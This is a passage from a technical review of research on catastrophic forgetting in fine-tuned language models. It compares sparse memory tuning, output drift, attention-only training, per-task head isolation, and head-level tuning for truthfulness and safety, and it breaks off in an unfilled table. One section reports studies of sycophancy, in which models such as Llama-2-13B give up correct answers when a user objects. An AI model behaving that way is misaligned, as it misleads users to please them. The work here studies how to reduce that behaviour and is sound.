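TF-IDF, a formula from document search, favours rows that few batches of general text use. Scoring rows this way caused almost no forgetting, but only because the model learned almost nothing. The score described earlier gave a gain of 2.5 points with very little forgetting, but LoRA gained 4.6 points. Making the strength of the memory layers trainable as well raised the gain to 3.4 points, but it also increased the drop on TriviaQA to 3.3 points.

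Gupta and colleagues report only one setting each for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so a LoRA run stopped at a gain of 2.5 points might also have forgotten little. They also trained the memory layers on 50,000 general assistant responses before the medical questions, and did not measure the effect of this step separately.

The original experiments give stronger evidence. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 facts and tested it on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. When the methods had learned the new facts equally well, the NaturalQuestions score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. They also varied the learning rate, the LoRA rank and the number of trained rows, and sparse memory fine-tuning still gave the best combinations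 of learning and retention. The main runs used a different optimiser for sparse memory than for the other methods, but sparse memory fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when all the methods used AdamW.

In one control, Lin and colleagues trained the same number of rows but chose those the batch read most often, without accounting for general text. The model learned about as much but forgot more. Training few weights was therefore not enough, and avoiding the weights that other text depends on helped. This matters for head selection because the PAD score doesn't measure how much other tasks need a head. Excluding the universal heads that Bair and colleagues identified would be a simple way to test whether adding such a safeguard helps.

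### Output drift as a rival explanation

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain forgetting by how far the model's outputs move, whatever the number of weights that change. Their measure is the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

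Shenfeld and colleagues first studied the link between divergence and forgetting in a small network that learns to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counts as correct. Suppose the original network gives "4" a probability of 0.60, "8" 0.20 and the odd digits 0.20 in total. Training could change these to 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04, or to 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04. Either way the network is right 96% of the time, but its divergence from the original is 0.18 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so they would expect more forgetting in the second.

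In the digit experiment, this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

The language-model experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings to compare retention at equal performance on the new task. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. They argue that this is because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which tends to keep its outputs close to the original ones.

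In a further test in the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the drift directly. They calculated which correct labels would move the network's outputs least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because only the supervised method's target changed.

### Few changed weights can still cause forgetting

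Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning does not forget less because it changes fewer weights. Earlier research had found that it changes only a small share of a model's weights, but they traced this sparsity to the bfloat16 number format, which rounds very small updates away. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the updates were no longer sparse, yet the models performed identically. Freezing heads differs from this rounding because it can also block large changes.

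In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) instead undid weight changes after training. They fine-tuned all of Llama-3-8B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model's average on four general benchmarks fell from 62.0% to 14.0%, and its score on the coding benchmark fell to zero. They then undid the smallest weight changes. Undoing up to 90% of the changes hardly affected performance on the new task, but the general scores stayed poor. Undoing more than 90% reduced the forgetting but harmed performance on the new task.

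The largest tenth of the changes was thus enough to cause serious forgetting. Huang and colleagues got a better result by also taking into account the size of the original weight $W$. They keep the changes $\Delta$ with the highest values of

$$|\Delta| - \overline{|W|}\,\frac{|\Delta|}{|W|}$$

where $\overline{|W|}$ is the average size of the weights in the matrix. If that average is 0.02, a change of 0.001 scores 0.0005 on a weight of 0.04 and −0.001 on a weight of 0.01. With this rule, the general average was 62.4% and accuracy on the new task was 89.7%, compared with 89.0% for full fine-tuning.

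ALPS also selects the parts of the model that change most, yet training the heads it selects led to less forgetting than training random ones. The result for individual weights may not apply to whole heads, or the weights that ALPS trained outside the heads may have affected the comparison.

### Training only attention in multimodal models

*How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compares training different parts of three models that process images and text. The researchers taught each model five skills in turn, including counting objects and reading clocks, and then tested it on eight general benchmarks. In each cell, the first number is the average gain on the skill being taught, and the second is the change on the general benchmarks after training on all five skills.

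| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| MLP layers | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| MLP layers except their output matrices | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |
| All attention matrices | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, training only attention caused no loss of general ability and gave almost the same gain as training the whole language model, so forgetting can be compared at nearly equal learning. On the other two models, training only attention also caused much less forgetting, but its gain was seven or eight points smaller.

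The results for the MLP layers are further evidence that the number of trained weights matters less than where they are. Each MLP layer has three matrices, one of which writes the layer's result back into the token vector. On LLaVA-OneVision, freezing that matrix reduced forgetting from 15.7 points to 2.1 and hardly affected learning, even though two thirds of the MLP weights were still trainable.

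Zhu and colleagues looked for output drift by training LLaVA-OneVision only to count, then having it describe ordinary pictures. Training the MLP layers made number words much more likely in the descriptions, one of which read "There are 2 photos in the photo". Training attention left the probability of number words near its original level. Across methods and training steps, this probability had a rank correlation of 0.84 with forgetting. When the researchers trained the MLP layers with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model's outputs, the general scores held up, as the drift explanation predicts.

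Zhu and colleagues trained every head and their model kept most of its general ability, so selecting heads isn't necessary for that. Freezing the MLP layers may explain much of P2D's advantage over full fine-tuning, but it doesn't guarantee that a model won't forget. P2D's LoRA baseline also left those layers unchanged, and it lost 11 points on MMLU.

P2D also freezes the attention output matrices. When Zhu and colleagues froze these matrices in LLaVA-OneVision, the gain on new skills fell from 24.9 to 14.9 points, while the change in general ability went only from −0.6 to +0.2. Some of P2D's retention could likewise come from learning less of the new task. A more informative test would train selected heads, random heads and all heads with the same other weights frozen, and compare their forgetting and output drift at equal scores on the new task.

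## Forgetting when tasks are learned one after another

Developers often train the same model on several tasks in turn, and training on a new task can make the model worse at earlier ones. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test whether giving each task its own attention heads reduces this forgetting. Their models usually kept more of the old task than models with all attention weights trained, but learned less of the new one. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate did slightly better overall.

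### Three ways to divide the heads

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on two or three tasks from among mathematics, coding and instruction following. Before training, they ranked the attention heads by gradient norm in the base model and divided them between the tasks.

Suppose a model has six heads, ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for mathematics and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6 for coding. The top–bottom rule assigns the three highest-ranked heads for mathematics (1, 2 and 3) to mathematics and the rest to coding. The round-robin rule alternates between the tasks, assigning each its highest-ranked free head, so mathematics gets 1, 3 and 4, and coding gets 2, 5 and 6. For sequences of three tasks, each task has a quarter of the heads to itself, and all three share the remaining quarter.

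The top–bottom rule needs only the first task's ranking, so a developer can start before knowing what the second task will be. Round-robin needs data for both tasks from the start.

### A limit on interference

Let A be the old task and B the new one, and let $S$ be the heads trained on B. Because gradient flow moves the weights of these heads directly against B's gradient, A's loss changes at the rate

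$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_A}{dt} = -\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_A\cdot\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_B$$

The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

$$\left|\frac{d\mathcal{L}_A}{dt}\right| \le G_A(S)\,G_B(S)$$

where $G_A(S)$ and $G_B(S)$ are the two tasks' gradient norms on the heads in $S$. Meanwhile, B's loss falls at the rate $G_B(S)^2$. Dividing one by the other shows that each unit of progress on B can change A's loss by at most $G_A(S)/G_B(S)$. Three imaginary heads illustrate this.

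| Head | Gradient norm for A | Gradient norm for B | Rate at which B's loss falls | Largest rate of change in A's loss | Largest change in A per unit of progress on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Head P is the best one to train on B because it matters a lot to B and little to A. Training head R can change A's loss only slowly, but it also lowers B's loss slowly. By the time training R has lowered B's loss as much as training Q would, it may have harmed A just as much.

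Heads like P may be rare in these experiments, because the heads rank in nearly the same order on all three tasks. If so, the top–bottom rule mostly assigns heads like R to B, while round-robin also assigns it some heads like Q.

Forgetting can be less than this limit. Training on B lowers A's loss if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, and at first leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles.

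### Why separate heads can still interfere

The limit on forgetting does not depend on which heads were trained on A, so training separate heads for A and B does not by itself guarantee that the limit is low. It is low only if A's loss is insensitive to changes in the heads that B trains.

Learning a new task can interfere with an old one even when the two tasks train different weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero, and the old task's loss is $(a+b-1)^2$. Training only $a$ on the old task moves it to 1, and the loss falls to zero. If training on the new task then changes only $b$, moving it to 0.5, the old task's loss rises to 0.25.

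At the start of the second stage, the old task's gradient in this example is zero, so the first-step limit allows no change. Shi and colleagues extend it to the whole of training on B. If the weights travel a distance $d$, their result is equivalent to

$$|\Delta\mathcal{L}_A| \le G_A(S)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_A d^2$$

Here $G_A(S)$ is the norm at the start of the second stage, and $\beta_A$ limits how fast that norm can grow as the weights move. In the example, $G_A = 0$, $\beta_A = 2$ and $d = 0.5$, so the result is exactly 0.25.

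This formula can even favour reusing the old heads. If training on A had reached a minimum for its own heads, the gradient of A's loss with respect to those heads would be zero, so the first term would vanish for them but perhaps not for others. In practice, though, the ranking of heads by gradient norm stays fairly stable during training.

The measured values of $\beta_A$ range from 0.0008 to 82. The largest came from using the top–bottom rule to train the 4B model on mathematics and then on instructions, yet the main mathematics score rose slightly. The formula explains what could cause forgetting, but $\beta_A$ alone does not predict where it will occur.

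Shi and colleagues also prove that two heads in the same layer do not interact in that layer's output, because the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one head. The same is true of the weights $a$ and $b$ in the example's sum $a+b$, but they still interfere because the loss depends on their total. Heads in different layers can also interact directly, since later heads take as input token vectors that earlier heads have changed.

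*Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2023) derives a stronger guarantee from a stronger assumption, that the old loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum. Forgetting after a weight change $\Delta$ is then $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. This is zero if the weights move only in directions where the old loss is flat.

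They argue that methods giving each task separate weights meet this condition, but they count only the curvature among the old task's own weights. This would be justified if the model switched off the newer weights when performing the old task, but in the Qwen3 experiments every head runs on every task.

The quadratic approximation also requires the weights to stay close to the old solution. Lanzillotta and colleagues checked this on a small network that learned to recognise digits at five rotations. With a very low learning rate, the loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.30 on average and the approximation was off by 0.15. With a learning rate a thousand times higher, the loss rose by 2.26 and the approximation was off by 1.55.

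*Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks, still forgot a lot when they used the blocks sparsely and evenly. The paper attributes this to attention, which mixes signals from different heads into one vector before the model chooses a block.

### Results for two tasks

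Using separate heads helped most clearly when Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding and then on instruction following. The table gives accuracy before and after the second stage.

| Weights trained | Coding before | Coding after | Instructions before | Instructions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads, top–bottom | 69.0 | 68.3 | 49.9 | 53.1 |
| Separate heads, round-robin | 68.0 | 64.3 | 49.8 | 55.5 |
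| All attention | 65.1 | 54.8 | 51.8 | 62.2 |
| All weights | 66.4 | 65.9 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

With all attention weights trained, the coding score fell by 10.3 points, compared with 0.7 for top–bottom and 3.7 for round-robin. The original model scored 64.6 on coding, so almost all of the 10.3 points lost were from ability it had before fine-tuning. On a second coding benchmark, the score fell by 13.8 points with all attention weights trained and by 8.3 with round-robin, but rose by 1.2 with top–bottom.

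The method that caused the most forgetting also produced the largest gain in instruction following, 10.4 points compared with 3.2 for top–bottom. If forgetting grew with the square of that gain, stopping the run at 3.2 points would have lowered the coding score by only about one point.

Full fine-tuning lost only 0.5 points on coding and gained 3.9 on instructions, so it did slightly better than top–bottom on both tasks. The other sequences show a similar pattern. Each cell below gives the changes during the second stage, first on the old task and then on the new one.

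| Model and sequence | Top–bottom | Round-robin | All attention | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics then instructions | +0.7 / +4.0 | 0.0 / +6.1 | −4.1 / +9.9 | −1.0 / +9.2 |
| 1.7B, instructions then mathematics | −0.3 / +5.9 | −0.3 / +6.7 | −0.1 / +11.7 | −0.2 / +10.4 |
| 1.7B, mathematics then coding | −1.7 / −0.5 | not reported | −3.1 / +5.3 | −0.8 / +3.5 |

When the smaller model learned instructions and then mathematics, its instruction score fell by no more than 0.3 points with any method. Using separate heads therefore had little forgetting to prevent, and it lowered the mathematics score by about four to six points. When the smaller model learned mathematics and then coding, the mathematics score fell less in the top–bottom model than in the model with all attention trained, but the top–bottom model's coding score did not improve.

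Full fine-tuning had a higher average of the two final scores than top–bottom in all four sequences, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. These gaps are small, and the results include only one score per setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

The learning rate may explain why full fine-tuning caused so little forgetting. Shi and colleagues used 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.000003 for the attention-only runs. A lower rate can reduce forgetting by itself, so training all attention weights at that rate is an important missing control. Another is dividing the heads at random.

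### Results for three tasks

With the shared rule, Qwen3-1.7B learned mathematics, then coding, then instruction following without severe forgetting, but the gains were modest. Its mathematics score was 34.5 after the first stage and 33.6 at the end, while its coding score fell from 59.3 to 58.7 during the last stage. Its instruction-following score rose from 41.7 to 47.3, compared with 57.3 when the top half of its heads were trained on that task alone.

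Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics, then instruction following, then coding. Its mathematics score fell from 55.7 to 53.9 over the two later stages, and its instruction-following score fell from 57.7 to 56.7 during the last. Its coding score rose only from 66.4 to 67.2 on the main test, but from 43.5 to 49.2 on the second benchmark. Shi and colleagues report no three-task runs that train all attention weights or the whole model, so the benefit of dividing the heads is unknown for three tasks.

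### Training new heads or the same heads again

A more direct experiment starts with two copies of a model that has finished the first task. On the second task, one copy trains the same half of the heads again and the second copy trains the other half, so both train the same number of heads. In the middle columns, the first number is the change on the old task's main test, and the second is the change on its other benchmark. The last column gives the final score on the new task's second benchmark.

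| Sequence and first-stage heads | Old task, new heads | Old task, same heads | New task, new / same heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics then coding, top half | −1.7 / −0.4 | −8.6 / −8.0 | 37.7 / 38.4 |
| 4B, mathematics then instructions, top half | +0.7 / −1.2 | −3.8 / −4.0 | 26.0 / 23.7 |
| 4B, mathematics then instructions, round-robin | 0.0 / −0.4 | +0.8 / −2.6 | 25.3 / 25.3 |
| 4B, coding then instructions, top half | −0.7 / +1.2 | −1.3 / −4.6 | 23.0 / 26.0 |
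| 4B, coding then instructions, round-robin | −3.7 / −8.3 | 0.0 / −9.0 | 25.0 / 24.7 |

Training new heads preserved the old task better in eight of the ten comparisons. Both exceptions came from round-robin runs on the 4B model. The largest difference was on the 1.7B model, where reusing the mathematics heads for coding erased 8.6 of the 10.9 points the model had gained in mathematics.

The top half of heads for one task also ranks highly for the others, so the reused heads may have forgotten more because they learned the new task faster. The new-task scores do not show whether this happened, because reused heads scored higher in two cases, new heads scored higher in two, and one case was a tie.

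Reusing the same heads for every task avoids another selection, but these results show that it can increase forgetting when a developer keeps training the same model. The developer can avoid this problem by starting each task from the base model and keeping a separate copy for each. Choosing new heads for each task is also limited by the number of heads, since two tasks that each use a different half leave none for a third.

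### Restoring the first task's heads

Shi and colleagues also tested where the model had stored what it learned. After the second stage, they restored only the first task's heads to their original weights. The results below are the earlier scores minus the reported changes.

| Model, sequence and rule | First task before reset | First task after reset | Original model | Change on second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
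| 1.7B, mathematics then coding, top–bottom | 35.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 | +1.3 |
| 1.7B, instructions then mathematics, top–bottom | 57.7 | 41.3 | 41.7 | +1.1 |
| 1.7B, instructions then mathematics, round-robin | 52.2 | 40.6 | 41.7 | −3.3 |
| 4B, coding then instructions, top–bottom | 68.3 | 64.3 | 64.6 | +0.4 |
| 4B, coding then instructions, round-robin | 64.3 | 63.5 | 64.6 | +0.6 |
| 4B, mathematics then instructions, top–bottom | 60.0 | 42.6 | 42.4 | +0.8 |
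| 4B, mathematics then instructions, round-robin | 53.2 | 43.3 | 42.4 | +0.8 |

The reset removes every change made in the first stage, so, as expected, the first task's score always returned to within 1.5 points of the original model's. The second task's heads were trained with those changes in place, but on the main tests they usually worked just as well without them. A developer could therefore remove one skill and keep the other without retraining.

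In the round-robin run on coding and then instructions, the model had no coding gain left. Restoring the coding heads raised the score on the second coding benchmark by 6.0 points, which suggests that the changes to those heads had become harmful on that benchmark.

The reset also lowered the second coding benchmark by 4.0 points in the 1.7B model trained on mathematics and then coding. Mathematics training had raised that score from 33.6 to 37.0, so the reset probably removed this gain. Losing a similar gain explains little of the 3.3-point fall in mathematics in the third row, because instruction training had raised the mathematics score by only 0.6 points.

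### Fixed and changing choices of parameters

Shi and colleagues choose all the heads in the base model, but the weights that matter may change as training continues. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, studied this for individual weights in supervised fine-tuning. Their method, Evolving Parameter Isolation (EPI), freezes the 1% of weights with the highest importance scores and trains the rest. The score is a running average of each weight's squared gradient $g_t^2$:

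$$S_t = 0.99\,S_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t^2$$

EPI rescales the scores within each layer and reselects the frozen weights every 500 steps. The control uses a fixed set of frozen weights chosen before the main training. On Llama-3-8B, full fine-tuning averaged 7.32 on a ten-point scale over five tasks, compared with 7.68 for the fixed set and 7.98 for EPI.

Only part of that last gain comes from updating the set. When the fixed set also used rescaled scores, it reached 7.82, so updating added 0.16 points, compared with 0.21 on Gemma-2-9B. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 9.4% of earlier performance on Llama-3-8B, while the fixed set lost 5.1% and EPI lost 4.7%. Most of the reduction in forgetting therefore didn't require updating the set. Lin and colleagues do not report results for freezing a random 1% of weights.

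About 62% of the weights in the first frozen set were still frozen at the end of training. Lin and colleagues conclude that more than half had been replaced, because the overlap between the first and last frozen sets was 44.7%. But that figure is the number of shared weights divided by the number of distinct weights across both sets, not by the number in the first set.

The change may also come largely from switching tasks. By the same calculation, two tasks share between 44% and 59% of their most important 1% of weights. Old scores also fade quickly from the running average, contributing less than 1% after 500 steps. EPI therefore freezes the weights that the current task would change fastest, the opposite of gradient-norm head selection. This can still protect old tasks if the same weights matter to both the old and current tasks, and the scores did correlate (0.72 to 0.75) with how much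 the old task's loss rose when each weight was disturbed.

In *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Panos, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) select the heads to train separately for each task. Their method, LoRSU, trains only the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. It ranks heads by squared gradient norm, picks two of the 16 in each layer, and trains them with LoRA. It also trains the highest-gradient weights in one MLP matrix per layer.

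Each dataset was split into five groups of classes, and the model was trained on the groups in turn. With 50 images per class, LoRA lost 10.3 points on earlier groups of traffic signs and 27.8 on satellite images, while LoRSU lost 0.5 on each. SPU, an earlier method that trains only selected MLP weights, lost 0.7 and 2.4, so most of the improvement over LoRA was possible without training any heads.

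Panos and colleagues also trained randomly chosen heads on traffic signs as a control. With 50 images per class, accuracy rose by 9.7 points with selected heads, 9.1 with all heads and 7.8 with random ones. Average accuracy on other datasets fell by 1.3, 0.9 and 1.7 points respectively. Training selected heads therefore improved accuracy on traffic signs the most, but training all heads caused slightly less forgetting.

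The sets of weights LoRSU chose for different groups overlapped by 15% to 25%, on the measure Lin and colleagues use. Panos and colleagues argue that this partial overlap is useful because completely separate sets would gradually change a large share of the original model. They did not test this by forcing the sets to be separate.

The same concern applies to the Qwen3 experiments. Training each of the two tasks on its own half of the heads changes every head by the end, whereas training both tasks on the same half leaves the other half unchanged. Testing both models on general knowledge would show whether protecting the earlier task harms abilities that neither task uses.

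## Training selected heads for safety, truthfulness and less sycophancy

Most of the experiments so far adapted models to tasks such as mathematics and coding. A few studies instead train selected heads to make a model refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully or stand by a correct answer when a user objects. This usually changed the behaviour and damaged other abilities less than full fine-tuning did. But training randomly chosen heads often worked nearly as well, and the new behaviour did not always carry over to other tests.

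### Pinpoint tuning against sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, for example by giving up a correct answer when the user questions it. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024; not the team behind ALPS) tried to reduce it with a method they call pinpoint tuning. They asked models questions from five datasets, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", then asked for a final answer. Llama-2-13B-Chat apologised almost every time and abandoned 81% of its correct answers.

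To find the heads responsible, they used path patching. The model reads one prompt in which the user doubts the answer and another in which the user agrees with it. For one head at a time, Chen and colleagues replaced its output on the first prompt with its output on the second, and measured the change in

$$F = \frac{y_{\text{apology}}}{y_{\text{apology}} + y_{\text{firm}}}$$

where the two terms are the model's scores for starting its reply with "Apologies" and with "Yes". If patching a head lowers $F$ from 0.80 to 0.76, the head's effect is 5%. The largest effect in the 13B model was 5.1%, and only about 4% of its heads had a noticeable effect. Switching off the highest-ranked heads one after another reduced the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

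They then trained the top 32 heads in the 7B models, 64 in the 13B model and 192 in the 70B model. This is 3% to 4% of the heads and at most 1.3% of the weights. In models with grouped-query attention, they trained only the query and output matrices, which avoids the problem ALPS has with shared keys and values. The training examples showed a model keeping its correct answers and correcting its wrong ones.

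The general scores in the table are averages over StrategyQA (a reasoning test), GSM8K and HumanEval.

| Model | Correct answers kept: original / full / pinpoint | General score: original / full / pinpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 / 80.0 / 80.3 | 26.1 / 12.4 / 28.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 18.9 / 84.1 / 86.7 | 40.4 / 34.8 / 40.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 23.7 / 86.1 / 91.3 | 48.1 / 36.7 / 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 / 78.5 / 84.7 | 45.9 / 20.3 / 48.8 |

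Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy at least as much as full fine-tuning on every model tested, without lowering the average score for general abilities. This is a fairer comparison than many tests of forgetting, because both methods taught the new behaviour about equally well.

The controls on the 13B model make the choice of heads look less important. Training random sets of 64 heads gave about four fifths of the improvement from training the selected heads, with the model keeping 74.1% of its correct answers on average over five sets. A model can also keep more correct answers just by changing its answers less often, whether they are right or wrong, so its accuracy after the challenge is a better measure. This accuracy was 47.6% with selected heads and 45.9% with random ones, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between random sets. Chen and colleagues did not report how training random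 heads affected the general benchmarks.

LoRA also preserved the model's other abilities. With LoRA, the model kept 79.7% of its correct answers, fewer than with pinpoint tuning, but scored slightly higher on both StrategyQA and GSM8K. Applying LoRA to only the selected heads raised the share of correct answers kept to 86.2%. Selecting heads therefore seems to help the model learn to keep its correct answers, but LoRA can preserve its other abilities without head selection.

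Chen and colleagues also tested the 13B model on survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research, in which the user first states an opinion. The original model agreed with the user 83.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% after pinpoint tuning and 80.7% after full fine-tuning. Training the model to withstand "Are you sure?" therefore had little effect on this other form of sycophancy.

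### Later tests of pinpoint tuning

Two teams have since compared their own methods with pinpoint tuning as a baseline. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained the top 48 heads of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on challenges to factual answers. On the same three kinds of survey question, the rate of agreement with the user changed by at most 1.5 points in either model. This fits the small effect in the original study. They do not report whether the models learned to withstand the challenges they were trained on, and they did not test general abilities.

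Their own method, which trains about 3% of the neurons in the MLP layers, had much larger effects, but some were in the wrong direction. In the 2B model, agreement on the philosophy questions fell from 90% to 50%, while agreement on the political questions rose from 50% to 80%.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tested pinpoint tuning on SmolLM3-3B with true/false questions. They asked each question with and without a user's opinion before it, and measured how often the opinion changed the answer. Training 32 heads cut this rate from 24% to 3%, and accuracy without the opinion rose by two points.

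The improvement did not hold under a second prompt, which also asked the model to predict how many people would answer "true". Opinions still changed 19% of the model's answers, and its accuracy was 12 points lower than the original model's with the opinion and 15 points lower without it. A baseline trained on the same questions without selecting heads reduced the share of changed answers to 1% under the first prompt and 2% under the second, with no loss of accuracy under either.

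Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that training only 32 heads on one format teaches behaviour that doesn't transfer. This is plausible, but they ran each method once and tested it on 100 questions. They also adapted pinpoint tuning to use LoRA. Without a run on 32 random heads, it is unclear whether the failure came from training so few heads or from how they were chosen.

### LoFiT on TruthfulQA

LoFiT, which adds a trained constant to the output of each selected head, gave some of the largest gains in truthfulness. Yin and colleagues trained it on half of TruthfulQA and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model ranked the true answer above the false ones.

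| Method | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 29.7 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| LoFiT, random 3% of heads | 55.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
| LoFiT, selected 3% of heads | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| LoFiT, selected 10% of heads | 60.2 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| LoRA | 60.8 | 52.6 | 56.3 |

LoFiT did far better than Inference-Time Intervention, which does not train its vectors. Most of the difference comes from the training, since trained offsets on random heads beat Inference-Time Intervention by 13 to 26 points. Choosing the heads added another 2 to 12 points. With 10% of the heads, LoFiT was about as good as LoRA on two models and better on the third. It trained at most 20,000 parameters, compared with at least three million for LoRA.

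The result also held when the models wrote their own answers. GPT-4 judged the answers, and Yin and colleagues multiplied the share that were truthful by the share that were informative to get a score. Llama 2-7B scored 58.9 with LoFiT, 56.6 with LoRA, 42.6 with Inference-Time Intervention and 33.1 without any changes.

The LoFiT paper checked for side effects by training Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA and testing it on three other question sets. TriviaQA accuracy was 76.5% before training, 76.7% after LoFiT and 73.5% after LoRA. On NaturalQuestions, the score rose 1.5 points after LoFiT and fell 0.9 after LoRA, and on MMLU neither method changed it by more than a point. The comparison didn't include training randomly chosen heads, so LoFiT could have preserved performance because it trains so few parameters, regardless of which heads it selects.

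These tests show that the model kept its knowledge, but they don't show that it became more truthful in general. The training and test questions both came from TruthfulQA, so a model could improve partly by learning what true answers look like in that collection. The multiple-choice scores should also be treated with caution, because Wang and Veitch later found that probe-selected heads lost their small advantage when the model wrote its own answers.

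### How CAST looks for heads that are safe to train

Safety training often lowers a model's scores on other tasks, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST) tries to reduce it by training only the heads where safety does not conflict with performance on other tasks. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) score every head before training, using 500 harmful prompts and 500 MMLU questions.

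The first part of the score, optimisation conflict, compares two gradients for the head's weights. One is for refusing the harmful prompts and the other for answering the MMLU questions:

$$O(h) = \frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}},\,g_{\text{util}})}{2}$$

This is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposed.

The second part is functional sensitivity. Cai and colleagues switch the head off and record how much the MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate change. They rank the heads on each measure from 0 (smallest change) to 1 (largest), and combine the ranks:

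$$S(h) = \exp\left(r_{\text{util}} - r_{\text{safe}}\right), \qquad C(h) = O(h)\,S(h)$$

Suppose a head's gradients have a cosine of −0.2, and its ranks are 0.9 for MMLU and 0.3 for refusals. Then $O = 0.6$, $S = 1.82$ and the conflict score is 1.09. A head with a cosine of 0.2 and ranks of 0.3 for MMLU and 0.9 for refusals has $O = 0.4$, $S = 0.55$ and a score of 0.22.

The conflict map plots the scores by layer and head, and most of the high scores are between layers 10 and 25. CAST trains the quarter of heads with the lowest scores and freezes everything else. In the main experiments, it applied LoRA only to the query matrices.

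The experiments may not have used this formula exactly. Cai and colleagues also ranked the heads by $S$ alone and divided them into quarters, whose average sensitivities for Llama and Qwen are 2.38, 1.86, 1.45 and 1.13. With the formula above, the lowest quarter should average well below 1, because subtracting the ranks gives many negative numbers. Leaving out the safety rank and taking $\exp(r_{\text{util}})$ for evenly spaced ranks gives 2.40, 1.87, 1.46 and 1.14, almost exactly the reported averages. If the program did this, its selection of heads did not depend on their importance for refusals.

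### Avoiding harm and finding benefit

ALPS, gradient-norm ranking and pinpoint tuning look for heads where training should help. CAST looks for heads where training should do little harm, and these may be different heads. By the same gradient-flow argument as for tasks learned in turn, the increase in utility loss for each unit of progress on safety is

$$-\frac{\lVert g_{\text{util}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert}\,\cos(g_{\text{safe}},\,g_{\text{util}})$$

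CAST's optimisation conflict includes the cosine between the utility and safety gradients but not the ratio of their norms. When the cosine is −0.2, training a head with utility and safety norms of 1 and 4 reduces utility by 0.05 per unit of safety progress, while training a head with norms of 4 and 1 reduces it by 0.8. The removal test may distinguish these heads, but it measures something different. CAST also does not check that a head has a large safety gradient, so it could select heads that do little harm because training them has little effect.

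### What CAST's experiments found

Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half with harmful requests and half with harmless ones. Each cell in the table gives the average score on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, followed by the average rate of safe responses on three sets of harmful prompts. All results are averages over three seeds. The last three rows add PCGrad, an existing method that removes the part of an update that conflicts with the other goal's gradient.

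| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
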